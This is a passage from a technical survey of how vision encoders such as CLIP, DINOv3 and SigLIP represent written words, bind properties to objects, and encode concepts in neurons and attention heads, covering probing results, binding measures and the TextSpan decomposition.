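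When the directions for two kinds of image are similar, one can help classify images of the other kind. Sonthalia and colleagues estimated a direction from one kind of image and used it to separate twos from threes in another, after centring on the average of ten images of the new kind. Encoders with higher similarity between kinds were also more accurate on this test, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Even in SigLIP, though, the similarities for digits are well below those within a kind, as in CLIP.

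### Written words and the things they name

Written words, like digits, raise the question of whether an encoder represents an image of the word "horse" and a photograph of a horse alike. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested this at every layer. They trained a logistic regression to recognise 143 object categories in photographs, then tested it on images of the category names in various fonts, sizes and backgrounds. They also trained on the words and tested on the photographs, and averaged the two accuracies. Their main comparison was between one CLIP, one DINO and one MAE encoder, each with about a billion parameters and trained on the same images.

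In CLIP, recognition of photographs improved steeply from about 40 per cent of the way through the network, and recognition of words from about 60 per cent. Transfer between words and photographs began to rise only after 90 per cent. In DINO and MAE, transfer stayed near chance at every layer, although probes trained and tested on words alone did well. These two encoders therefore encode which word is in the image, but they do not represent it similarly to pictures of the thing it names.

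Spelling could produce a misleading match, so Karki and colleagues paired 90 category names with words that differ by one letter, such as "horse" and "house". For each photograph they computed

$$\Delta=\cos(\text{correct word},\text{photograph})-\cos(\text{similar word},\text{photograph})$$

In the early and middle layers, all three encoders gave almost the same similarity to both words. Only CLIP's deepest layers gave the correct word a clearly higher similarity. An association with just the general look of the letters would not produce this difference.

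Karki and colleagues also used CLIP to match pictures of fruit with written phrases. It did best on number ("3 apples"), then on size ("tiny orange"), and worst on direction ("apple right of banana"). It was above chance on all three in its deepest layers, but seldom ranked the correct match first. The result for direction is compatible with Sophon's high scores for left and right, because Sophon's probes learned from labelled examples, while Karki and colleagues compared image and phrase vectors without further training.

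An encoder can also learn this link without captions. A 7-billion-parameter DINO encoder transferred between words and photographs in its deep layers, while the 300-million and 2-billion-parameter versions did not clearly do so. The largest version had also trained on 8 billion images instead of 2 billion, so either its size or its data could explain the difference. Selecting training images that contain text helped the 2-billion-parameter version only modestly.

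Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, found stronger evidence in DINOv3. They wrote each word $w$ on 96 background photographs $x_s$. For comparison, they put a scrambled version of the lettering, $\tilde w_s$, in the same place. The average difference between the encoder's outputs is

$$\hat\tau_w=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(x_s\oplus w)-f(x_s\oplus\tilde w_s)\big]$$

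where $\oplus$ stands for writing on the photograph. Subtracting the average over all the words leaves a direction for each word. They computed a direction for each ImageNet class in a similar way, as the average vector of its photographs minus the average over all classes. No probe or other fitted map connects the two.

The table gives three tests. The first is whether a country's capital is among the ten words nearest to it, out of 1,560. The second is whether a word's ten nearest words include a particular word that is unrelated in meaning but usually differs from it by one letter. The third is whether the class that a word names is among the ten classes nearest to that word, out of 1,000.

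| Encoder | Capital | Similar spelling | Named class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-H | 60.0% | 60.7% | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 60.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| DINOv3-L | 11.7% | 82.0% | 12.0% |
| DINOv2-G | 0.0% | 36.7% | 0.5% |
| Web-DINO-1B | 0.0% | 54.7% | 2.0% |
| CLIP-B | 55.0% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| SigLIP2-B | 18.3% | 94.7% | 63.0% |
| Untrained ViT-B | 1.7% | 33.3% | 0.5% |

An untrained network finds a third of the similarly spelled words because their images share most of their pixels. It finds almost no capitals or named classes, so similar letter shapes can't explain DINOv3-H's results on those tests. The link to photographs also remained when the researchers estimated the class directions only from images without detectable text, with the average similarity between a word and its class falling only from 0.234 to 0.230.

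Averaging over 96 backgrounds with varied fonts, colours and sizes also makes it unlikely that the result depends on one style of lettering. But the knowledge is uneven. In DINOv3-H, only 6 per cent of synonyms were among the ten nearest words. The figure was 10 per cent in DINOv3-7B, 20 per cent in CLIP-B and about 70 per cent in language models that received the words as text.

Web-DINO-1B's failure also helps to interpret the study by Karki and colleagues, whose billion-parameter DINO encoder comes from the same family. A classifier trained on photographs could fail on words merely because all images of words differ from photographs in the same way. Gjølbye and colleagues removed any such constant difference by centring both sets of vectors, and still found no link in Web-DINO-1B. The link is therefore probably missing there, at least in a form that similarity or a linear classifier can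 detect.

It is unclear how DINOv3 learned about words. Its training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, many of which may contain text. An image with "Berlin" and "Germany" written on it would connect the two words even without a caption, so a model trained only on images can still be exposed to language. Model size alone can't account for what DINOv3 learned, because the smaller DINOv3-H was trained to imitate DINOv3-7B but links words to photographs about twice as well. Gjølbye and colleagues can't explain this gap.

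### Whether differently trained encoders converge

DINOv3 and CLIP reached similar results on written words despite very different training. This fits a general trend proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), in which models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, develop increasingly similar representations as they grow. A 2025 survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, reports that representations also become more alike among vision models as the models become larger and more capable.

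Vectors from different models can't be compared entry by entry, since even their lengths may differ. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items whose vectors are nearest to item $i$ in model $A$, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for model $B$. For $n$ items, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is

$$m_k(A,B)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means the two models have the same neighbours for every item. When a vision model is compared with a language model, each item can be a photograph with its caption. With $k$ neighbours and $n$ items, two unrelated models would score about $k/(n-1)$ by chance, which is 0.1 for ten neighbours among 101 items and 0.006 for ten among 1,561.

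The number of items also affects what the score measures. In a small collection, a beagle's nearest neighbours may be whatever other dogs there are, so two models can match if both merely separate dogs from everything else. In a very large collection, the neighbours are other beagles in similar poses, so a match requires the same fine distinctions. According to Gjølbye and colleagues' summary, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement between images and captions weakens on larger collections and mainly reflects coarse overlap in meaning.

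In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the similarity scores for biases related to model size. They still found significant agreement between local neighbourhoods, but little evidence that the overall structures converge. This leaves a weaker claim than the original: large models often represent the same things as similar, but don't necessarily arrange the whole space alike.

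The experiments on written words fit the weaker claim. In DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B, 12 to 14 per cent of a word's ten nearest neighbours are also among its ten nearest in language models, far above the 0.6 per cent expected by chance. But some of this overlap has nothing to do with meaning, since it reaches up to 5 per cent in vision models with no detectable information about word meanings. This is presumably because similarly spelled words are often neighbours in both kinds of model.

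Measures of overall structure can mislead in the same way. Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two models through their tables of similarities between all pairs of items. If $K$ and $L$ are these tables after centring, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

On images of words, the largest MAE encoder has a CKA of 0.54 with SigLIP 2, compared with 0.48 for DINOv3-7B, even though MAE's representations showed no sign of word meaning and those of the other two models did. MAE and SigLIP 2 received the same letters, and the similarity of the letters' shapes is apparently enough to produce a high CKA.

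Muttenthaler and colleagues provide evidence that encoders do not, as a general rule, converge on similar structures for photographs. Before fine-tuning, encoders trained with different objectives had dissimilar structures, and the supervised classifiers differed most from the rest. Fine-tuning all of the encoders to imitate the same human-like similarities made them much more alike, but a shared training target would have that effect whether or not encoders converge without one.

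Two encoders can both recognise objects well but store the information in different places. *RADIO1D* (2026) compared the patch tokens of SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 on COCO photographs. In DINOv3, neighbouring patches had strongly related vectors, and the main directions of variation followed visible structures such as fur or a leaf. SigLIP 2 had the weakest relation between patches of all the encoders compared, and three of its tokens stood out as summaries of the whole image. A score based on one pooled vector per image would not show this difference, which matters a great deal for labelling individual pixels.

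## Whether an encoder records which property belongs to which object

An encoder can make colours and shapes easy to decode without recording which colour belongs to which shape. Suppose one photograph shows a red cube beside a blue sphere, and another shows a blue cube beside a red sphere. Probes for red, blue, cube and sphere should all give positive results on both photographs. Telling the photographs apart requires a record of how the colours and shapes are paired. Researchers call this pairing of properties with objects "binding", a term from the psychology and neuroscience of vision.

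### Two ways to keep the scenes apart

Suppose an encoder has one vector each for red, cube, blue and sphere, and adds up the vectors of whatever is in the image. Then

$$f(\text{red cube, blue sphere})=v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{sphere}}=f(\text{blue cube, red sphere})$$

The two scenes get the same vector, so no readout can tell them apart, however powerful it is.

One way out is to have a vector for each conjunction, such as "red cube". The scenes then differ as long as

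$$u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}\neq u_{\text{blue cube}}+u_{\text{red sphere}}$$

This requires $u_{\text{red cube}}$ to differ from $v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{cube}}$, because otherwise both sides reduce to the same sum. It also takes many vectors, since eight colours and eight shapes make 64 conjunctions, compared with 16 separate properties.

An encoder can also avoid this ambiguity by keeping the objects in separate tokens. If one patch token holds $v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{cube}}$ and another holds $v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{sphere}}$, plain sums are enough, because a readout can recover the pairings from which properties share a token. Averaging the tokens makes the sum ambiguous again, since a blue cube and a red sphere would give the same result. An encoder could therefore bind properties in its patch tokens and lose the binding in its pooled vector.

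### Matching images with captions

The evidence that CLIP fails at binding came from comparing images with captions. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, compared an image with its caption and with rearranged versions of that caption. CLIP often failed to prefer the right one, as if the caption were an unordered collection of words. Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, used captions that each name a single object. That test is less fair to CLIP because, for an image of a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong caption "yellow cube" mentions something from both objects and so may match the whole image better than "yellow sphere" does.

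Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, repeated the swapped-caption test on computer-rendered scenes of two objects. CLIP chose the right caption in 50 to 58 per cent of test scenes, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Reading images and captions separately

A model could choose the wrong caption because of the image vector, the text vector or the comparison between them, so Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on each kind of vector alone. Each probe predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube, in scenes whose combination of two coloured objects did not occur in training. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of caption choice before and after their proposed repair.

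| Scenes | Image probe | Text probe | Caption choice, CLIP | Caption choice, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals, colour depends on side) | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, colour independent of side) | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

The reported baseline for the probes is random guessing among eight colours, which scores 12 per cent. This is too low, because a readout that detects which two colours are present, but not which object has which, can guess between the two. That scores 50 per cent on PUG:SPARE, where the colours always differ, and about 56 per cent on CLEVR, where they match in one scene out of eight. Probes on CLIP's image vectors still score far above this, so in these scenes the vectors do encode which colour belongs to which object, in a form that a linear probe can read.

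It is less clear how general this binding is. A probe for the cube's colour can output "red" only if its training data included red cubes, so the new test scenes must be new pairings of familiar objects. An encoder could pass this test with a separate, unrelated vector for every coloured shape.

Koishigarina and colleagues also looked at scenes with up to ten objects. The image probes' accuracy fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent, while the text probes stayed above 80. Some of the fall comes from stricter scoring, because a crowded scene may contain several cubes and the probe has to get all their colours right.

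In another test, the scene contains many green spheres and red cubes, and a linear probe has to detect a single red sphere among them. Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent with up to 35 objects. Koishigarina and colleagues take this as evidence of binding, but a probe could also pass by comparing counts. Without a red sphere, the scene has as many red objects as cubes, and adding one gives it one more red object than cubes. If the embedding were just the sum of the property vectors of all the objects, a linear probe could still detect this difference. CLIP seems unlikely to encode counts that precisely for 35 objects, but the test doesn't rule it out.

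The proposed repair leaves both encoders frozen and multiplies the text vector by one learned matrix $A$ before the comparison:

$$\text{score}=f_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot A\,f_{\text{text}}(y)$$

Training starts with $A$ as the identity matrix and uses captions with swapped properties as wrong answers. The near-perfect results on rendered scenes support the claim that the binding was in both vectors but CLIP's similarity score did not reflect it. This is plausible because a CLIP training batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in which object is red.

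The matrix helps less on photographs. It raised accuracy from 63 to 69 per cent on the attribute test of the ARO benchmark and from 62 to 74 per cent on the swapped captions of SugarCrepe. Fine-tuning all of CLIP on similar wrong captions reached 71 and 75 per cent, so the matrix achieves most of the gain from full fine-tuning. The errors that remain after both repairs may have causes other than a poor comparison.

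### Scenes as sums of objects

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, the same group (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) examined what form the binding takes. They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain it. On PUG:SPARE, the sum of two object vectors explained 75 per cent of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, or 84 per cent with separate vectors for each position. Position-specific vectors for colours and animals alone explained 71 per cent. Most of the variance is therefore compatible with a bag of properties, and binding is encoded in a fairly small remainder.

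The object vectors can also be used to edit a scene's embedding. When one object's vector is subtracted and another's is added, the nearest neighbour of the result is usually the embedding of the scene with that replacement. This is the conjunction solution, in which a scene's embedding is the sum of its object vectors, but each object vector contains more than the sum of vectors for the object's properties.

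Some binding can be read from an encoder even without training, as the earlier results on random features would suggest. Uselis and colleagues scored a scene as correct only if the probe ranked both objects that were present above every absent one. Accuracy was 96 per cent with CLIP's image vectors and 71 per cent with those of an untrained encoder. However, the sum of two object vectors fits the untrained encoder much less well than it fits CLIP, explaining 47 to 53 per cent of the variance.

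Uselis and colleagues then trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, and tested them on coloured shapes left out of training. Probes applied to the predicted embeddings could usually identify the colours and shapes, but for the image encoders they identified the right objects in at most 20 per cent of scenes. The vector for a blue cube therefore seems hard to predict from the vectors for red cubes and blue spheres. This may be why the image and text encoders disagree, since each could have its own arbitrary vector for every combination. The result doesn't show that CLIP fails on unfamiliar objects, because its image encoder computes vectors from pixels, while the small networks had only labels.

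Single-vector embeddings can avoid this failure. Uselis and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes, and these models generalised to new combinations once training covered enough of the possible ones. The share needed was about half when there were 400 possible objects and about 30 per cent when there were 2,500 or more. The models' embeddings fit a rule that multiplies property vectors entry by entry, but the same rule failed on CLIP and DINOv2.

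### Crowded scenes

Two objects are the easiest case. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used scenes of 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. Let $O$ be the list of objects present and $F$ the list of colours and shapes present. They define binding information as $I(O;Z)$, and the part that goes beyond knowing the properties as

$$I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z)$$

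A perfect bag of properties scores zero on this second measure. The test scenes have 39.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects and 7.0 bits about the properties. The table shows how much several probes recovered from DINOv2-Large. The quadratic probe can multiply pairs of entries, and the attention probe learns which patches to weight for each object.

| Probe | Reads | Binding information | Share of total | Share beyond properties |
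|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | CLS token | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | CLS token | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Four-layer network | CLS token | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Attention | Patch tokens | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

In these scenes, a linear probe on the CLS token recovers which properties are present but almost nothing about which object has which property. The change of encoder is unlikely to be the main reason, because DINOv2 did about as well as CLIP in the two-object tests of Uselis and colleagues. Success with two objects therefore doesn't extend to crowded scenes, at least for linear probes.

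Huang and colleagues conclude that the CLS token encodes less than half of the binding information, but 48.5 per cent is only a lower bound. Even a fairly simple readout can recover 92.2 per cent of this information from the patch tokens.

Huang and colleagues also forced the quadratic probe to use the same weights for "red" in every red object and the same weights for "cube" in every cube. The probe did only 2.4 bits worse, which suggests that the CLS token encodes conjunctions in a fairly systematic way. This seems to conflict with the arbitrary vectors that Uselis and colleagues found, but both results can hold if part of the vector follows a common rule and the rest does not. A probe can ignore the rest, while a network that predicts the whole embedding must predict it too. Huang and colleagues did not hold out any coloured shapes, so their result is weaker evidence about new combinations.

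*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports an even larger gap in SigLIP. Each image contained a small target, a circle or triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these had the target's colour and others its shape. A readout got credit only if it was right on both the original image and a version in which the target had swapped colour or shape with another object. The swap doesn't change how many objects have each colour or each shape, so counting them can't help.

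Probes on the average of the patch tokens or on SigLIP's summary vector scored at most 3.5 per cent, where chance is 2.8. A probe that learned which patch tokens to weight scored 93.5 per cent, and one that received only the target's tokens scored 99.3. Probes on the same pooled vectors were nearly perfect when the target appeared alone.

The reason is easy to see for the average. If changing the target affects $M$ of $N$ tokens, then

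$$\Delta z_{\text{average}}\approx\frac{M}{N}\,\overline{\Delta x}$$

where $\overline{\Delta x}$ is the mean change in the affected tokens. With 4 tokens out of 576, the average moves by less than 1 per cent of that change. A probe could make up for this with larger weights if nothing else varied, but the other objects vary too. In the pooled vectors, replacing the other objects caused 7 to 15 times as much variation as changing the target. With the learned attention, the ratio was about 0.3.

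Results on photographs are much weaker. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked for the colours of two objects of the same category in one image, such as the upper and the lower animal. Both answers were correct in about 4 per cent of cases with pooled vectors and in 17 per cent with attention guided by the question. Even a probe given the tokens from the correct box reached only 33 per cent. The tokens may lack the colour, the probe may be too weak, or the colour labels may be unreliable, and these scores don't show which.

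### Whether two patches belong to the same object

If the patch tokens keep objects apart, they might also record which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with a probe that takes two patch tokens $x$ and $y$ from one photograph and estimates the probability that they show the same object:

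$$p(x,y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x^{\top}Wy+b)}}$$

The matrix $W$ is symmetric, so the order of the patches doesn't matter. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. These are the scores at each encoder's best layer:

| Encoder | Accuracy | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 0.65 |
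| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 0.13 |

Li and colleagues infer that encoders acquire this ability from particular kinds of training. DINOv2's result is strong, but the others are less impressive when compared with another of the study's baselines. That baseline, a single threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings, scored 77.2 per cent. MAE scored lower, and CLIP scored less than 6 points higher. The comparison between DINOv2 and CLIP may also favour DINOv2, which processed each photograph whole. CLIP processed it as several smaller crops, so information could not pass between patches in different crops.

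Two patches can also score as "same object" when they only share a category. In a test image with several red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 separated the cars, while later layers increasingly grouped them. By the last layer, many pairs of patches from two identical cars scored close to 1. Someone who needs to count cars may therefore do better with a middle layer.

To test whether this information matters, Li and colleagues took the component of each token that the probe reads at layer 18 of DINOv2-L and shuffled it among the patches. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 44.1 to 39.2 per cent for labelling categories and from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent for separating individual objects. Because they retrained the segmentation layers after shuffling, these drops show that the remaining information was less useful for segmentation. DINO's training loss also rose from 0.618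 to 0.675, which is better evidence that the later layers use the component. But the component may also encode position or category, which shuffling would disrupt too. Shuffling a random component of the same size would help show how specific the effect is. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link to performance on other tasks.

The probe could also succeed because nearby or similar patches usually belong to one object. *I Walk the Line* (2026) made similarity less useful by using objects identical in shape, colour and texture, then rotated or rearranged the patches within them. It reports that the probes are sensitive to an object's continuity beyond what similarity and proximity explain. Some of that sensitivity may come from the scrambled images being unfamiliar, since the probes were trained only on intact ones.

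Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the chance that a probe recognises two patches as part of the same object falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, then levels off above zero. This held for DINO and CLIP encoders, two datasets and three kinds of probe. The two ends of a bus are therefore harder to connect than the two ends of a cup, and average accuracy doesn't show this difference.

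Singal also found that partial occlusion has no effect after accounting for object size. But Huang and colleagues found that the share of binding information beyond properties fell from 58.7 to 45.0 per cent as objects in rendered scenes hid more of each other. They read colours and shapes from pooled vectors, though, and an object can lose the part that reveals its shape while its visible patches remain easy to group.

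## Neurons and attention heads that respond to concepts

To train a probe, researchers choose a property, such as depth or colour, and look for a way to predict it from a whole representation. They can also work in the opposite direction, picking one part of the network and looking for what the images that activate it have in common. The smallest such part is a neuron, or unit, a single entry of a layer's output. In a vision transformer, this usually means one of the thousands of entries in the expanded vector of a feedforward module.

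### Scoring neurons against labelled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this search for convolutional networks, where each unit produces a coarse map of activations over the image. They combined several datasets into one, called Broden, with labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset. The region of image $x$ above the threshold is the unit's mask $M_k(x)$. They then compared it with the labelled region $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$:

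$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This intersection over union is 1 if the regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, and labelled it with the concept that gave that score.

A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If the mask and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of about 8 per cent of that area is enough. But the method also makes high scores impossible for concepts that cover much more area than a unit's mask. If sky covers 20 per cent of the pixels and a unit's mask covers 0.5 per cent, the unit scores at most 0.025 even when its whole mask lies on sky. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of units passed the threshold even in the network with the most detectors, and that only about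 a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. It also objects that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the unit to recognise the concept.

In the most informative experiment in *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 units of one layer by a random rotation matrix, which mixes all the units together. The number of distinct concepts detected by individual units fell by 80 per cent. A linear probe would not have revealed this change, because it can undo the rotation and find the same information as before. The drop shows that individual units in that network were much better aligned with concepts than arbitrary directions were.

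We can't assume that the individual entries of every vector in a transformer are interpretable. Hardly anything in the architecture treats individual entries of the residual stream as special, because the non-linear function acts inside the feedforward modules. This is a good reason to look for interpretable neurons in those modules.

### Neurons that respond to a subject in any form

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of convolutional CLIP models. For each neuron, they looked at the images that activated it most, artificial images optimised to activate it, and the English words that activated it when written as images. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, comic drawings, and the written word "spider". Others responded to emotions, regions, brands or art styles in photographs,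 drawings and written words. They judged 76 per cent of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable, 18 per cent to have several meanings, and 6 per cent to be uninterpretable.

The researchers made these judgments themselves, mostly from strong activations, and weaker activations can mean something else. For a neuron that responds to East Africa, they labelled over 400 images without seeing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and similar national symbols. Medium activations were far more common and mostly reflected the ethnicity of people in the image, so the top images alone don't show what the neuron usually responds to. The label fit a Donald Trump neuron better, since over 90 per cent of the images at its highest activations were related to him, but the neuron also responded more weakly to his colleague Mike Pence.

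If a neuron responds to both a thing and its written name, later layers can't distinguish the two from that neuron's activation alone. Goh and colleagues therefore predicted that writing on an object could change how CLIP classifies it, and confirmed this with what they call typographic attacks. When they wrote "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. In an example from OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a post released with the paper, dollar signs activate a finance neuron and cause the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank.

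Those results concern CLIP models from 2021. Their error rates don't apply to later encoders, but the cause may well persist. Gjølbye and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 also place many written words near the classes they name. This makes typographic errors plausible in both, but it doesn't measure how often a written label would outweigh the object it is attached to.

### Neurons with several meanings

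A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Goh and colleagues found one neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, probably because the spellings are similar. Another responds to actors and velociraptors, and they couldn't rule out coincidence as the reason.

One explanation for such neurons is superposition, where concepts outnumber dimensions and their directions overlap. Suppose an encoder has only two neurons and represents three concepts:

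$$\text{ship}=(0.87,\,0.5),\qquad \text{car}=(-0.87,\,0.5),\qquad \text{lemon}=(0,\,-1)$$

The second neuron has the value 0.5 for both ships and cars, so it is polysemantic, but the encoder still distinguishes the concepts. A ship detector can take the dot product of the representation and the ship direction, and replace a negative result with zero. If the image contains only one of the three objects, the detector gives 1 for a ship and 0 for a car or a lemon. If it contains a ship and a car, the representation is $(0,1)$, so the ship and car detectors both give 0.5 and the lemon detector gives 0. But an image with all three has the representation $(0,0)$, the same as an empty image. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts occur together.

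A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons can represent two concepts as perpendicular directions that don't overlap, but if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both concepts.

A catalogue of neurons is an unreliable guide to what an encoder represents. Switching off a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated concepts, disturbs more than one of them, and a concept without its own neuron may still be represented by a direction in activation space. For example, OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, yet found no San Francisco neuron. Researchers try to get around these problems by using sparse autoencoders to search for concept directions instead of examining neurons one by one.

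### Splitting CLIP's output among attention heads

An attention head outputs a vector rather than a single number, so a list of the images that activate it can't summarize it. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used CLIP's text encoder to describe these vectors.

Because of the residual stream, the final CLS token is a sum of its starting value and all the module outputs. CLIP multiplies this sum by a matrix $P$ to obtain the image embedding $f(x)$, which it compares with text embeddings. Multiplying a sum by $P$ is the same as multiplying every term by $P$ and then adding:

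$$f(x)=P z^{0}_{\mathrm{CLS}}+\sum_{\ell}P\,\mathrm{Attention}_\ell(x)_{\mathrm{CLS}}+\sum_{\ell}P\,\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x)_{\mathrm{CLS}}$$

(The formula leaves out normalisation, which for any given image only rescales and shifts the terms.) Each attention term is itself a sum over heads $h$ and tokens $i$:

$$P\,\mathrm{Attention}_\ell(x)_{\mathrm{CLS}}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,\ell,h},\qquad c_{i,\ell,h}=\alpha_i^{\ell,h}\,P\,W^{\ell,h}z_i^{\ell-1}$$

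The weight $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ is the attention from the CLS token to token $i$ in that head, and the head's matrix $W^{\ell,h}$ determines what it copies from the token. Every $c_{i,\ell,h}$ is a vector in the same space as the text embeddings. One head at one patch contributes $c_{i,\ell,h}\cdot g(t)$ to the match with a text $t$, where $g(t)$ is the text's embedding, and the contributions of all the terms sum to the total match. This arithmetic holds for any CLIP vision transformer, but it is less certain that a text describes a single term well, partly because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the space.

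Gandelsman and colleagues tested which modules' direct contributions matter by replacing them with their averages over many images. Doing this for all the feedforward modules lowered the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-L only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. Doing it for the attention modules also made little difference, except in the last four layers, so only the 64 heads in those layers remained to be explained.

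### TextSpan and the roles of heads

Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm, TextSpan, describes one head at a time:

1. Run the encoder on many images and record the head's contribution to each embedding.
2. Take a pool of candidate descriptions, here 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT, and keep the part of each text embedding that lies in the space the head can write to.
3. Multiply every description by every recorded contribution, and choose the description whose scores vary most from image to image.
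4. Remove the chosen direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions.
5. Repeat until there are enough descriptions.

The third step uses variance because a description that scores equally high on every image doesn't show what the head distinguishes. The fourth step prevents repetition. Once the algorithm has chosen "red", most of the variation that "scarlet" would explain has been removed, so the next choice has to account for some other difference between images.

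The table lists some of the descriptions found for the ViT-L, with the roles the researchers assigned after reading them. Layers are numbered from 0 to 23.

| Head | Role | Two of its top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | "An isosceles triangle", "A sphere" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" |
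| Layer 21, head 11 | Geography | "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |

The counting head's descriptions include both counts of objects and written numerals. This fits the finding by Sonthalia and colleagues that CLIP represents the two with a partly shared direction.

As a check, the researchers kept only the part of each head's contribution that 60 descriptions could express, and averaged out everything else in the embedding. ImageNet accuracy was still 72.77 per cent, so the descriptions capture most of what these heads contribute to classification. This doesn't confirm the heads' roles, because 60 descriptions can span a large part of a head's output even if they share no theme. The roles may also seem slightly more coherent than they are, because the researchers added sentences on themes they had already noticed, such as colours. Many heads had no clear role.

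Better evidence for the heads' roles comes from using them to change CLIP's behaviour. The Waterbirds dataset pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water and land, and CLIP often misclassifies a water bird shown on land. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads they had labelled as encoding location with their average values. In the ViT-L, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. The best of five attempts at ablating ten random heads reached 57.7 per cent. The labels evidently identified heads that carry information about the background, at least in this model. In a ViT-B, the gain over the best random attempt was 5 points, and in the larger ViT-H, ablating the labelled heads raised accuracy only from 37.2 to 43.3 per cent.

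Adding up the terms for each patch instead of each head gives a map of how much each patch contributes to the image's match with a text. But patch tokens in late layers also contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a patch's score can depend on things outside it.

### Effects that pass through later layers

The decomposition covers only what each module writes directly into the final CLS token, which Gandelsman and colleagues list as a limitation. If a neuron in layer 9 detected snow in a patch and a head in layer 11 copied the result into the CLS token, the decomposition would attribute the whole effect to the head. The feedforward modules could therefore still be necessary to CLIP, even though their direct effect is small.

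In a follow-up, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced what each neuron contributes through later attention heads. When neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ is active, it adds a fixed vector $w_n$ to a token, multiplied by its activation $p_i$ at that token. Substituting this into the formula for the heads gives the neuron's second-order effect:

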